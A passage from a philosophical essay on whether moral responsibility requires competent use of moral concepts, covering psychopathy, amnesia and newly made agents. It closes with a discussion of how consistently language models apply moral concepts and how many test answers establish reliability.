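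A harder case would be a boy who helped Jim for the same reason as Huck but had no moral concepts. Arpaly's principle seems to imply that he would deserve praise too, provided he could respond to Jim's personhood without such concepts. But she sets aside the implications for moral responsibility in general, and Semler points out that she is concerned with the worth of particular acts, not with which beings are moral agents. The Huck case therefore shows that someone can deserve praise for an act while misapplying a moral concept to it, but not that someone without any moral concepts can deserve praise.

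Arpaly's examples of blame challenge the condition more strongly. She describes a mother who runs her adult son's life and cannot understand the idea of paternalism, however often others explain it. The mother is baffled that he could know what to do without somebody telling him. Arpaly regards this blindness as one way of being unresponsive to moral reasons, which on her account is the basis of blameworthiness. Todd and Tognazzini's condition would excuse the mother, because she can't recognise the reason against what she is doing. Each view has some merit, since her son may fairly think that she shows him too little respect, and may also come to think there is no point in demanding that she recognise this.

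### What an act reveals

Attributionists would agree with the son's first thought, because they hold that people are responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements (their views about what matters and what counts as a reason). Fredericks (2018), in *Moral Responsibility for Concepts*, explains Angela Smith's version of the view with the example of forgetting a friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but forgetting can reflect a judgement that the friend isn't very important, in which case the friend can reasonably ask for a justification. If a serious memory disorder is the cause, there may be no such judgement and nothing to justify. T. M. Scanlon took a similar position in *What We Owe to Each Other*, though Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, notes that Scanlon's views have since changed.

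Being responsible for something in Smith's sense doesn't settle whether the person deserves praise, blame or neither, or whether anyone should express it.

Attributionism still requires some concepts, because an agent that makes evaluative judgements must be able to treat some considerations as reasons and dismiss others. Fredericks notes in a later paper, *Moral Responsibility for Concepts, Continued*, that theories of responsibility all require mental activities such as choosing, knowing or judging. These have propositions as their content, so if concepts are the parts of propositions, a responsible agent must be able to grasp concepts. But this argument does not require them to be moral concepts. Someone can judge that another person's pain is no reason to stop without thinking of the pain as morally relevant or of the act as wrong.

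Fredericks also argues that people can be responsible for having and using particular concepts. She gives three reasons, which parallel Smith's reasons for holding people responsible for their attitudes. First, concepts are connected to evaluative judgements, since someone who has the concept of injustice will be disposed to judge that injustice is bad. Second, people can revise their concepts in response to reasons. Fredericks grew up with a biological concept of race and gradually replaced it with a social one as she learned more science and history. Third, people sometimes assess one another for the concepts they use, and often have good grounds to. In her home town of Fairfield, Iowa, some residents called followers of a local meditation movement "roos", from "guru". Fredericks thought less of them for sorting people this way, even when they said something harmless, such as that roos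 eat a lot of vegetables.

If this is right, misusing a moral concept is not always an excuse, because an agent may have to answer for the misuse itself. One of the two advisers discussed earlier protected the secrets of permanent staff but not those of temps. Suppose it regards what temps tell it as gossip, never as confidences. A temp whose secret it exposed could reasonably ask why it makes that distinction. If the reason is that it thinks temps don't matter, the way it uses the concept of a confidence is part of the temp's complaint.

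Fredericks is confident that people can be responsible for not using a concept they have, but says in the later paper that responsibility for lacking one would need further argument. Her examples concern people who could have thought better if given new information or a good argument. They support holding people responsible for misusing concepts, but not the stronger claim that an agent with no moral concepts could be responsible.

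### A company that cannot consider the harm

Piovarchy argues for something closer to that stronger claim. Suppose the founders of a company, ACME Co., write into its constitution that its decision procedure may never take account of reasons that favour the environment. ACME then destroys forest and pollutes the groundwater of a village in the Amazon. ACME seems unable to judge its options properly, or to act on such a judgement, so Pettit's conditions for group responsibility would excuse it. But Piovarchy thinks the villagers could appropriately blame ACME, even once they understood that it could not have decided otherwise.

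He contrasts it with Wonka Co., which poisons a river because it does not know its waste is harmful and has no reason to check. Neither company can be moved by the harm it does, but ACME knows about the harm and goes ahead, and so expresses the judgement that harm to the villagers is no reason to stop. Wonka expresses no judgement about them. For an attributionist, this difference is why only ACME is to blame. ACME's inability to consider the harm as a reason is no excuse, and may be what the villagers object to.

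One might say instead that the villagers should blame the founders, or blame ACME for adopting the constitution. Piovarchy accepts that the founders may also be to blame. But he thinks the villagers object mainly to what ACME is doing to their water now, rather than to its failure years ago to protect its future ability to make better decisions. He also admits that some philosophers won't share his reaction to the case.

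Even those who share it can keep a fairly strong concept condition. ACME has what Piovarchy calls a "local" deficit. It might be able to complain that a supplier had cheated it, or to keep a promise to its staff. Like Clara, who can't or won't see that she humiliates her brother, it could be competent with moral concepts in general but blind in one area. The example therefore counts against requiring an agent to be able to recognise the particular reason it ignored, but less clearly against requiring some competence with moral concepts.

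Piovarchy's theory also requires some consistency. Smith allows that someone may fear a spider she sincerely believes is harmless, and that both attitudes can be hers. But Piovarchy thinks that a group whose decisions are too haphazard is more like a young child, and that a group that was inconsistent enough would not be responsible at all, because its decisions would no longer reflect any stable view of what matters. So even an attributionist needs an agent's judgements to be somewhat consistent, though the judgements may be appalling, as ACME's are.

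### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical features include callousness, a lack of empathy and guilt, and a manipulative style. Psychopaths often know what others consider wrong and can talk about it fluently, so philosophers have used them to test whether responsibility requires more than knowing the rules. According to *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (Ramplin and Ayob), philosophers tend to favour exempting psychopaths completely, while clinicians and courts are more comfortable with the view that impaired moral understanding reduces their responsibility without removing it.

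The usual argument for exempting people who lack moral concepts from responsibility starts from empathy. Most people learn that hitting someone is a different kind of wrong from parking on a double yellow line because they are moved by the suffering that hitting causes. Someone who isn't moved may see both acts as only against the rules. If so, he doesn't understand what is distinctive about moral demands, and it is unfair to blame him for ignoring them.

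Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, defends this argument but also offers another, meant to work even if psychopaths know what morality requires. He thinks the blame people deserve depends on the content of their acts, which includes what they intend and what they knowingly disregard. Following Arpaly, he holds that acts done for moral reasons have the most moral content, acts that disregard a recognised moral reason have less, and acts by someone who never registers such reasons have the least. A psychopath may knowingly ignore his victim's distress, but he does not register it as a distinctively moral reason, so Levy thinks he deserves much less blame than an ordinary offender.

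Levy compares the psychopath with an anthropologist who knows the rules of the community she is studying but doesn't think they bind her. He then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath breaks a rule that everyone around him considers moral, but nobody should condemn him for it. When he breaks a genuine moral rule, the situation looks the same to him, so Levy concludes that his ignorance excuses him there too.

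An attributionist can answer that the psychopath knows how the two situations differ. Staying at home during the hunt hurts nobody, but when he stabs someone, he knows that it hurts and treats the pain as unimportant. Matthew Talbert, whose view Piovarchy adopts, thinks this is enough for blame. The psychopath may be unable to think that his victim's moral status is a reason not to harm him, but he can think that his victim's pain is not a reason, which is objectionable. Levy's comparison shows that the psychopath feels equally free to break both rules, but not that his attitude to other people is the same in both cases.

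Levy has a second argument, which is less vulnerable to this reply. He thinks many psychopaths can't properly imagine their own past and future. One prisoner said he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these. Someone with so little grasp of what it is to live with plans may be unable to understand what he takes from others when he kills or injures them. Levy reports that another psychopath felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. If that man couldn't see the difference, his acts expressed contempt for his victims' pain but not for them as persons. Levy restricts this argument to lower-functioning psychopaths, since others carry out long-term plans successfully, and he allows that the impairment and the excuse may both come in degrees.

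### What fluent answers show

Many philosophers who think that psychopaths lack moral understanding rely on a 1995 study by R. J. R. Blair. Blair asked a small sample of incarcerated psychopaths whether certain acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them, a test of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. According to Levy, they did not reliably do so. But they tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, whereas people who saw moral rules as mere conventions would be expected to say that authority could suspend any rule. Blair suggested that they were trying to appear reformed, in the hope of early release. Other writers have replied that, taken at face value, the answers suggest that psychopaths see every rule as a moral one.

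In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) modified the task so that offenders could not make a good impression by calling every transgression morally wrong. Participants had to sort a list of transgressions into moral and conventional ones, knowing that half belonged to each kind. The study compared 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy to healthy people outside prison. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the score did, and so did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

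Levy objects that the new format changed what the task measures. Blair had asked people whether they thought an act was wrong whatever the rules said. In Levy's view, Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked which acts most people would consider wrong regardless of the rules, and an anthropologist could answer that question about a community while having no sympathy for its morality. He adds that IQ explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, as one might expect if participants were working out how others use moral language. He also notes that the emotional component of the psychopathy score did predict worse performance.

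The forced choice can also reveal an ability to rank offences that Blair's format would have hidden, but it doesn't show whether someone thinks conventional rules are different in kind from moral ones. Suppose a man thinks all ten offences on a list are wrong whatever anyone says, but that hitting is slightly worse than talking in class. If someone asks him about each offence separately, he will call all ten moral and get five right. If he knows that exactly five are moral, he can pick the five he considers worst and may get all ten right with the same opinions.

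Levy's objection doesn't establish that the offenders were mimicking other people's judgements, and Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that earlier studies had not proved a deficit. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own moral judgements from their knowledge of other people's, using online participants with different levels of psychopathy. Some said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's.

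People with psychopathic traits may also differ from others less in how they judge than in how they act. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students answered questions about dilemmas where harming someone would bring about a greater good. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like weaker reactivity with intact receptivity, and people with that combination are usually to blame for what they do. However, the participants were not diagnosed psychopaths, and they were only predicting their own behaviour.

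Across the research, psychopaths' deficit in moral judgement looks small or uncertain. Larsen cites a meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), which combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found no robust differences in moral judgement. Jalava and Griffiths (2017), in *Philosophers On Psychopaths*, argue that philosophers who excuse psychopaths on empirical grounds have misread the studies. Real psychopaths may therefore be a poor example of people who know moral words but not what they mean. Philosophers can still ask whether such a person would be responsible, but it would be rash to excuse an actual offender by assuming that he is one.

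These experiments matter for the sustained-use requirement because someone who has merely learned how others talk could keep giving correct answers indefinitely. Suppose that competent judges and skilled mimics each answer 95 per cent of ordinary moral questions correctly. Even a hundred correct answers would then leave the odds that an agent is competent unchanged. Now suppose that 90 per cent of competent judges but only 45 per cent of mimics answer a better question well. Each good answer then doubles the odds that the agent is competent, and good answers to five such questions multiply the odds by 32 if the answers are independent.

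Better questions might ask for the agent's own view when it has nothing to gain by pleasing anyone, or concern cases so unfamiliar that it has no established usage to copy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes a similar point about standard dilemmas. Someone who says it is wrong to push a bystander in front of a trolley may be thinking of the victim's distress, or may just know the rule against deliberately hurting people.

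Poor answers to moral questions can also mislead. Huck's moral judgments make him look worse than he is, and Blair's prisoners may have answered badly because they were trying to sound good.

The skilled mimic is also a problem for the concept condition. On the use-based view of concepts, the anthropologist has the concepts of the people she studies, and a fluent psychopath may well have the concept of wrong. Levy would still excuse the psychopath, because the psychopath doesn't believe the moral judgements he voices. If Levy is right, having moral concepts is not enough for the kind of responsibility he has in mind. The agent must also be able to see moral considerations as reasons that apply to it.

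### Which kinds of responsibility need moral concepts

Responsibility in the attributability sense doesn't require sustained competent use of moral concepts. ACME's pollution expresses its view of the villagers, and a psychopath's violence expresses his view of his victim, even if neither agent can think of what it did as wrong. Each must be able to weigh considerations and do so with reasonable consistency, but the considerations don't have to include moral ones.

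Answerability requires a little more, because an agent must be open to a demand for its reasons. A psychopath can meet this demand in a sense. If asked why he robbed an old man, he can say that he wanted the money and that the man's fear didn't matter to him. This is a bad justification, but it addresses the question. If answerability requires only this, he needs the concept of a reason but not the concept of wrong. Smith would say that he is then morally responsible in the only sense there is. Shoemaker disagrees, and he uses psychopathy, among other cases, to argue that Smith's account leaves out some kinds of responsibility.

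The condition is most plausible for accountability because, as Watson argued, a person who can't tell a moral demand from a threat can't take the demand as it is meant. The powers Wallace describes, to grasp and apply moral reasons, are relevant for the same reason.

Piovarchy would reject this argument because he thinks blame is a protest, not an attempt to persuade the wrongdoer. A victim who storms off without waiting for a reply has still protested, and other people may be the ones who need to hear it. Piovarchy is right that blame can have a point even when its target will never understand it. But such a protest rejects what the act expressed, so it requires only that the act be attributable to the agent. It is not obviously fair to also hold the agent accountable for failing to comply with a demand he couldn't understand. If blame is only ever protest, it doesn't involve accountability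 in Watson's sense, and the concept condition no longer applies.

To be accountable, an agent must be able to understand the moral demand made of them, but doesn't need a history of correct moral judgments. Suppose Huck had turned Jim in, believing it was right. If Jim had accused him of betraying a friend, Huck might have answered that Miss Watson had her rights, but he would have understood the accusation.

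## Can an agent be responsible for one act without a past or a memory?

Huck would have understood Jim's accusation partly because he had spent years among people who made promises and accused one another of breaking them. Another agent might understand it equally well without any such experience, or after forgetting it all. This agent would have moral concepts but no past uses of them, or none it could recall. Its case is therefore a test of whether responsibility requires using moral concepts over time as well as having them.

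### Passing acts and lasting character

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argues that blame requires something that outlasts the act. Actions are "temporary and perishing", he writes, so an act can bring a person honour or infamy only if it comes from something in their character. He thinks this explains why we blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones. A hasty temper may be permanent, but it operates only at intervals and does not affect the whole character.

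Hume's argument requires a lasting cause in the person rather than a long record of acts, though it might seem to favour a long record over a single act. A record consists only of more acts, each as short-lived as the first, and a thousand of them would not reflect on a person unless something in the person produced them.

Virtue ethicists are also wary of judging character from a record of past acts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes Rosalind Hursthouse, who says that no virtue ethicist would ascribe honesty to someone because of a single honest action "or even a series of them". Her reason is that a virtue is "multi-track", meaning that it shows in many kinds of behaviour and feeling. A cashier who has given the right change every day for ten years may just be afraid of the camera above the till. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe qualities like compassion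 in terms of what an agent would do across a broad range of circumstances.

Responsibility for an act doesn't require a matching character trait, however. Suppose a treasurer who has kept a charity's accounts scrupulously for thirty years takes £200 from the cash box one evening. Hume could say that she must always have been somewhat greedy, but he could say something like that about any act. Or he could say that the theft doesn't reflect on her, but then she wouldn't be to blame. More plausibly, she is to blame because she could see what was wrong with taking the money, whether or not she had a lasting inclination to steal. An agent need not keep that ability after the act, as the case of the short-lived letter-reader suggested.

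### A person made this morning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks home and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that it could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and could not mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. If he is right, a replica that said "That would be a betrayal" would have no concept of betrayal, and would not be accountable on any view that requires moral concepts.

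This is a reason to think that responsibility depends on history, but not on a history of competent judgement. The replica lacks the contact with people and things that gives words their meaning. Even a boy who had misused the word "betrayal" throughout his childhood would have had plenty of that contact.

Other philosophers think a replica could mean and understand as much as anyone else. In "Responsibility and Globally Manipulated Agents" (2004), McKenna compares two women. Suzie Normal grew up in the ordinary way. A god has just created Suzie Instant as her psychological duplicate, with the same values, abilities and apparent memories. When they face the same choice, they do the same thing for the same reasons. McKenna argues that someone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism can reasonably hold them equally responsible.

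Suzie Instant's missing past affects which wrongs she can commit. If each woman reveals a secret that she remembers a colleague telling her in confidence, only Suzie Normal betrays a confidence, because nobody ever confided in Suzie Instant. Suzie Instant also can't break a promise until she has made one. But she believes that the colleague trusted her and reveals the secret anyway, so she shows the same disregard for him as Suzie Normal does. She can also be cruel to someone with whom she shares no past, for example by mocking a stranger's stammer.

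Philosophers who think responsibility is essentially historical disagree about what the history must be like. Fischer and Ravizza require agents to have made the mechanism that produces their actions their own, so they would apparently not hold Suzie Instant responsible at first. Mele requires that certain things not have happened to the agent. In one of his cases, manipulators work overnight on Sally, an exceptionally kind woman, and replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She kills someone the next day, and Mele thinks she is not responsible because the manipulators bypassed her own control over what she values. Suzie Instant had no earlier values for anyone to remove, so she can apparently meet Mele's condition without any history.

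Anyone who agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility depends only on a person's present state will also hold Sally responsible. McKenna has since defended a modest historical theory.

Mele's approach seems to explain best what is disturbing about Sally's case, which is that other people destroyed the character she had. Nothing like that happened to Suzie Instant. The worry that she is a puppet of the god who made her depends on the god's having plans for her, and it fades if we imagine that lightning made her instead. If she knew that her mockery would hurt the stranger, and could have stopped, it would be strange to excuse her because she was made only that morning.

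### The first act of a responsible life

Instant agents are hypothetical, but every responsible adult was once a child who had never been responsible for anything. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele discusses four-year-olds who are tempted to snatch a toy from a younger sibling. They have some self-control and some idea of what will happen if they do it, and he thinks they can bear a small degree of responsibility.

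If responsibility required a record of earlier acts for which the agent was responsible, no child could start one. The constitutive reading avoids this problem because it requires only a record of using moral concepts competently. A girl can use "unfair" and "promise" well for years before anyone holds her fully responsible for breaking a promise. Parents often follow roughly this pattern, reproaching children mildly at first, partly to give them practice.

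The reading still needs a reason why the record matters once the child has the ability. Two twelve-year-olds, Ines and Rosa, might understand equally well what it is to keep a confidence. Ines comes from a large family and has kept and told hundreds of secrets, while Rosa has been ill for most of her childhood and learned about secrets mainly from novels. In their first week at a new school, each tells the class what a friend told her in private. If Rosa understands as much as Ines, it is hard to see why only Ines should be to blame. We might blame Rosa less, but probably because we suspect that novels left gaps in her understanding.

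### Moral judgement without memories

Neurologists have studied people who have a past but can't recall it. A patient known as K.C. lost his episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through, after a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer re-experience events from any period of his life or imagine new ones. But his intellect and language were intact, he still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, and he was polite and friendly.

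Another patient, H.M., could not form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who wrote that H.M. had "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong". When she asked him about his surgeon, he said he was glad that what the surgeon had learned from him had helped others.

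These are anecdotes, but experiments also suggest that moral judgement can survive the loss of episodic memory. In *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016) gave a standard set of moral dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, which episodic memory depends on. The participants could judge the dilemmas and, like other people, were more reluctant to approve of harming someone for a greater good when they vividly imagined being there.

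McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men with hippocampal damage and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence on fifty short scenarios. In thirteen of these, the participant usually had to decide whether to kill one person to save others. For example, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crew member so that the remaining oxygen would last for everyone else. The patients agreed to such acts significantly less often than the healthy men did. They also had stronger emotional reactions, measured by skin conductance, and said they had decided by emotional instinct. The healthy men reported weighing their distress at the act against its consequences, which they pictured. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients' difficulty in picturing these consequences let the emotional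 reaction dominate.

*Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) describes the earlier findings on amnesia and moral judgement as inconsistent. Even if McCormick and colleagues are right, the patients did not seem to misunderstand the dilemmas, and many thoughtful people would refuse to shoot the crew member. The result may show that losing episodic memory makes it harder to take some considerations into account, which would narrow a person's competence. In other tasks, patients with hippocampal damage respond strongly to moral information. According to the 2018 review, they changed their opinion of someone's character more than healthy people did after learning that the person had done wrong.

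However, these patients acquired their moral concepts long before their illness or injury. Their cases show that someone can keep using moral concepts without remembering earlier uses, but they don't show whether anyone could acquire those concepts without being able to remember earlier uses.

### Forgetting a promise

Dementia can damage memory and moral judgement separately. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed seventeen studies, most of them about behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality and social conduct early on. Patients with this condition were more lenient than healthy people about failed attempts to harm someone, and in some studies harsher about accidental harm. They seemed to have trouble combining a person's intention with the outcome. People with Alzheimer's disease,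 which typically begins with memory loss, usually kept their aversion to harming others. But Alzheimer's also impairs reasoning and conceptual knowledge as it progresses, so this pattern doesn't show what any particular patient understands.

Suppose Nadia has early-stage Alzheimer's. On Monday her neighbour tells her that he is moving out, and asks her not to mention it until he has told his daughter. Nadia promises, and says it would be cruel for the girl to hear it from someone else. By Wednesday she has forgotten the promise but not the news, and she tells the daughter about the move.

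Nadia understood on Monday what she was promising, and her disclosure on Wednesday doesn't show otherwise. She no longer knew the news was a secret, which excuses that one act but does not exempt her from responsibility in general. If she had told the daughter out of mischief ten minutes after promising not to, the neighbour could fairly have blamed her. If she knows her memory is failing, he might also blame her a little for promising without writing it down.

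Forgetting would excuse the adviser only in part, whether it was a person with a poor memory or an AI system that keeps nothing between conversations. If it no longer remembered its verdict about Maya, nobody could reasonably blame it for failing to reconcile that verdict with what it said about Tom. But it didn't need to remember Maya to see that Tom had spoken in confidence and had a lot to lose.

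### Remaining to blame

Whether Nadia is a responsible agent when she acts is a different question from whether she will still be blameworthy years later. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson argue that blameworthiness can fade. They accept that it will always be true that someone was blameworthy when she acted, but deny that she must therefore be blameworthy now. Similarly, a champion swimmer may be slow at eighty even though it will always be true that she was fast at twenty.

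Khoury and Matheson answer the natural objection that she is still the person who did it by arguing that someone can remain the same person while keeping nothing of what distinguished them. On a common psychological theory, a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, desires and intentions, and each link need only connect neighbouring periods. Suppose a man loses 1 per cent of his remaining original traits every year. After 50 years he will have about 61 per cent of them (0.99⁵⁰), but after 500 years he will have less than 1 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰), although he changed very little in any one year.

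Khoury and Matheson imagine Leon, a ruthless conquistador who massacres the inhabitants of an island at the age of 30, then drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. By the age of 530 he has the psychology of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. They think he is no longer blameworthy, because blaming someone involves attributing a flaw to them, and Leon no longer has one. He might still owe compensation if he had profited from the massacre. They conclude that a person's blameworthiness diminishes as their relevant psychological connections to the wrongdoer weaken. Doing some charity work would not be enough, because the person's psychology has to change deeply.

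Hume's argument about character leads to a similar view. He says that repentance wipes away every crime if the person's life and manners also reform, because acts make a person criminal only insofar as they prove criminal principles in the person's mind. Khoury, in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, likewise rejects the assumption that a blameworthy person stays blameworthy no matter how much they repent.

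In *Still Guilty*, Clarke defends the opposite view, that once someone is blameworthy for something, they always are. He argues that neither a complete change of psychology nor enough guilt, punishment or forgiveness would end their blameworthiness. People who hold this view can admit that reproaching Leon now might be pointless or unkind. Khoury and Matheson answer that if he is still worthy of blame, he must still be flawed, whether or not anyone should reproach him. But this assumes that blame attributes a present flaw. If blaming Leon means only judging that he once massacred people out of contempt for them, that judgement is still accurate 500 years later.

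Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, disagrees with both sides. He holds that wrongdoers are blameworthy as long as they deserve harm, including setbacks to their interests, and become less blameworthy as they receive it. He thinks someone can remain blameworthy after death, such as a man who torments his neighbour with loud music for years and dies unrepentant. On Khoury and Matheson's view, a wrongdoer who was blameworthy while alive is not blameworthy once dead. *Blameworthiness and Time* (2021) argues that someone may even be blameworthy now for something she has yet to do.

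Forgetting a wrong does not, by itself, end blameworthiness on any of these accounts. Suppose a man with severe amnesia insults a nurse on Monday because he looks down on foreigners, and has forgotten it by Tuesday. He still has the same contempt, so Khoury and Matheson could say that he is still to blame. He could also take the nurse's word for what happened and apologise. Confronting him every morning might be cruel, since he would always be hearing of it as if for the first time, but that is a reason to stop reproaching him rather than to think he is innocent.

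The loss of moral understanding is more serious. Khoury and Matheson describe Brian, who does something blameworthy and later suffers brain damage that could leave him with the mental capacities of a two-year-old. They think he would then no longer be blameworthy for what he did, because only a moral agent can be blameworthy. Clarke's view implies that he still would be. But neither side doubts that Brian was to blame when he acted, or makes this depend on how he used moral concepts afterwards.

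### What the cases do to the three readings

Suzie Instant is a serious problem for the constitutive reading, because she seems blameworthy for mocking the stranger although she has no record of moral judgement. Its defenders can deny that she is blameworthy, but the histories required by Davidson and by Fischer and Ravizza are not records of competent judgement. They would have to show that such a record contributes something a newly made agent could not already have.

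The capacity reading fits these cases better, as long as it doesn't require the capacity to last. Suzie Instant has the capacity when she mocks the stranger, and Brian had it when he did wrong, though he later lost it. Nadia's case shows that an agent may need more than an understanding of promises to keep them. If her memory fails, she also needs something to remind her, such as a notebook or a helpful relative. Without that, she may be responsible for what she says but have an excuse for later forgetting it.

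Amnesia makes little difference to the evidential reading, because other people can remember what the agent has forgotten. Corkin could vouch for H.M.'s standards even though he couldn't remember any occasion when he had met them. Suzie Instant's new neighbours would be in a worse position, because her sincere stories of keeping promises and settling quarrels as a child would not be evidence of anything she had done. To find out whether she understood why mocking the stranger was wrong, they would have to ask her about that and many other cases.

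## How steadily do AI systems apply moral concepts?

Anyone who wonders whether a language model understands moral concepts is in much the same position as Suzie Instant's neighbours. A language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text, then to converse and carry out tasks. Its training text contains many moral judgements, but other people made them, so they are not a record of the model's own. Researchers have therefore asked these systems hundreds of thousands of moral questions. The answers are often good, but how steady they are depends greatly on what changes between questions.

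### Performance and competence

In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site.

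Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence, one of which is imitation. Models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may only repeat someone else's reasoning. A person who has only learned how others talk about morality poses the same problem, but a language model has far more to copy from. Haas and colleagues recommend testing with unfamiliar cases, such as one involving artificial insemination and unusually complicated family relationships.

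Moral questions also involve many considerations that affect one another. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test therefore has to vary relevant and irrelevant details separately, and it should vary the format too. According to the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they could reply briefly in their own words or had to choose from a list.

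The remaining obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single set of correct answers to compare a model with. But this pluralism doesn't justify every kind of variation. Two advisers can reasonably disagree about whether to report a colleague's drinking. If one adviser tells someone in the morning to report it and tells someone else in the afternoon to stay silent, each piece of advice may be reasonable, but the two people could fairly ask what was different about their cases.

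### Reasons as well as verdicts

If competence depends on why a model gives an answer, counting correct answers measures it only indirectly. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and three-quarters compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that there is usually no such standard, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions.

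They would rather ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable agent, one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes understandable mistakes. They put particular weight on the reasons, because a justification helps other people cooperate with an agent only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases. This is close to Brandom's point that the adviser's reasons for keeping Maya's secret also committed it to keeping Tom's.

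This proposal works only if the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had checked this. A tester could check by changing the fact that the model cites. If the adviser says that a disclosure is wrong because Maya has not given permission, the tester can ask again about a version in which she has. An unchanged verdict would be some evidence that the lack of permission was not the real basis, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since the adviser may have had another sufficient reason, such as a risk to Maya's job.

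### How many correct answers are enough?

If an agent misjudges one case in 20 on average, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that it judges 20 cases in a row correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A tester who hears 20 correct answers therefore can't rule out such an agent.

Researchers commonly reject a hypothesis at the 95 per cent level if results at least as good as theirs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time were the hypothesis true. An agent with a 5 per cent error rate has a 5.1 per cent chance of answering 58 cases in a row correctly, and a 4.8 per cent chance of answering 59. So a tester needs 59 straight correct answers to reject an error rate of 5 per cent or more, or 92 out of 93 if the agent makes one mistake. Rejecting an error rate of 1 per cent or more takes 299 straight correct answers.

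An agent that errs in only 2 per cent of cases would usually fail the same test, because it has about a 30 per cent chance of passing 59 cases in a row. Failing is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unreliable, even though passing is strong evidence of reliability.

These figures also assume that the tester draws cases at random from those the agent will face. The adviser that misjudged one confidence in twenty, always a temp's, would pass 20 random questions more than a third of the time, but a single question about a temp's confidence would reveal its fault. Any finite record also fits rival concepts, as Clara's verdicts fitted "quong", so even 299 passes can show only that an agent rarely errs on the kinds of cases tested.

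### Why one conversation is not many tests

A language model writes a reply by predicting what should come next in the text it is given. In a conversation, that text normally includes everything both sides have said so far, so when the model gives a second verdict about a secret, its first is part of the input. Early verdicts, good or bad, can make later ones more like them. The effects of complaints and flattery from the user can build up in the same way.

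Suppose a tester holds six conversations of ten questions each and gets 60 correct answers. If the answers were independent, that would be enough to reject an error rate of 5 per cent. But if the first answer in each conversation determined whether the other nine were correct, the tester would have only six independent results. An agent that got the first answer wrong in 5 per cent of conversations would still answer all 60 questions correctly about 74 per cent of the time. Real conversations probably fall somewhere between the two.

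A tester can largely avoid this problem by asking each question in a new conversation. But this shows only how the model behaves at the beginning of a conversation, and the adviser's trouble came ten exchanges later. To learn whether a model stays competent for 20 turns, the tester has to treat each whole conversation as one trial. To rule out a mistake in 5 per cent or more of such conversations, the tester would need 59 without an error, or 1,180 judgements.

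Earlier turns in a conversation measurably affect a model's answers. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about pairs of patients who needed the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney. The patients were alike except that one had harmed their own health, for instance by smoking. The study tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. In the main experiment, each model answered a whole set of scenarios in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in context. In a variant, each question came in a new conversation.

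When deciding who should get the kidney, the models chose at random 83 per cent of the time in the long conversations and 64 per cent of the time in the short ones. They also rated patients as somewhat more responsible for their behaviour in the long format, at about 4.4 on a five-point scale against 4.0. Of 130 comparisons between formats, 72 per cent showed a statistically significant difference, though not always in the same direction. The main pattern of answers was the same in both.

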